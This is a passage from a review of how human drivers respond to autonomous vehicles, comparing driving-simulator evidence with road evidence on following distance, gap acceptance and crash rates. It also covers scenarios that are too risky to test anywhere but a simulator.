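### Where the two kinds of evidence meet

Simulator and road findings agree best on the direction of fairly simple reactions. In field data, drivers follow AVs more closely, which roughly agrees with the weak evidence from Reddy and colleagues' simulator that drivers stop closer to a car that looks automated. Simulator and road findings agree better that hesitant AVs cause confusion.

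Findings about gaps are less consistent. Drivers in the 18-person field test accepted smaller gaps around AVs, but those in the Delft simulator study left larger ones when recognisable AVs drove aggressively. The AVs behaved differently in the two studies, so the results don't necessarily contradict each other. A team would have to test the same AV behaviour in both settings to find out whether the simulator caused the difference.

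Crash rates in the simulator clearly don't predict accident rates on the road. A commuter who merged twice a day and crashed as often as the human pairs in Delft would have an accident about once a month. The comparison between the AV and human drivers might still hold in real traffic, though.

Some questions still belong in a simulator because testing them on a road would be reckless. George and colleagues could steer a car towards a virtual motorcyclist to see how quickly people intervened. The New York team could test an AV that did not yield in almost 200 encounters. A team can also find out whether drivers learn to exploit an AV that always stops, and what happens when a later version doesn't. Newly qualified drivers can drive alongside an unfinished policy in a simulator because they can restart the lap if it learns to push them into the barrier.
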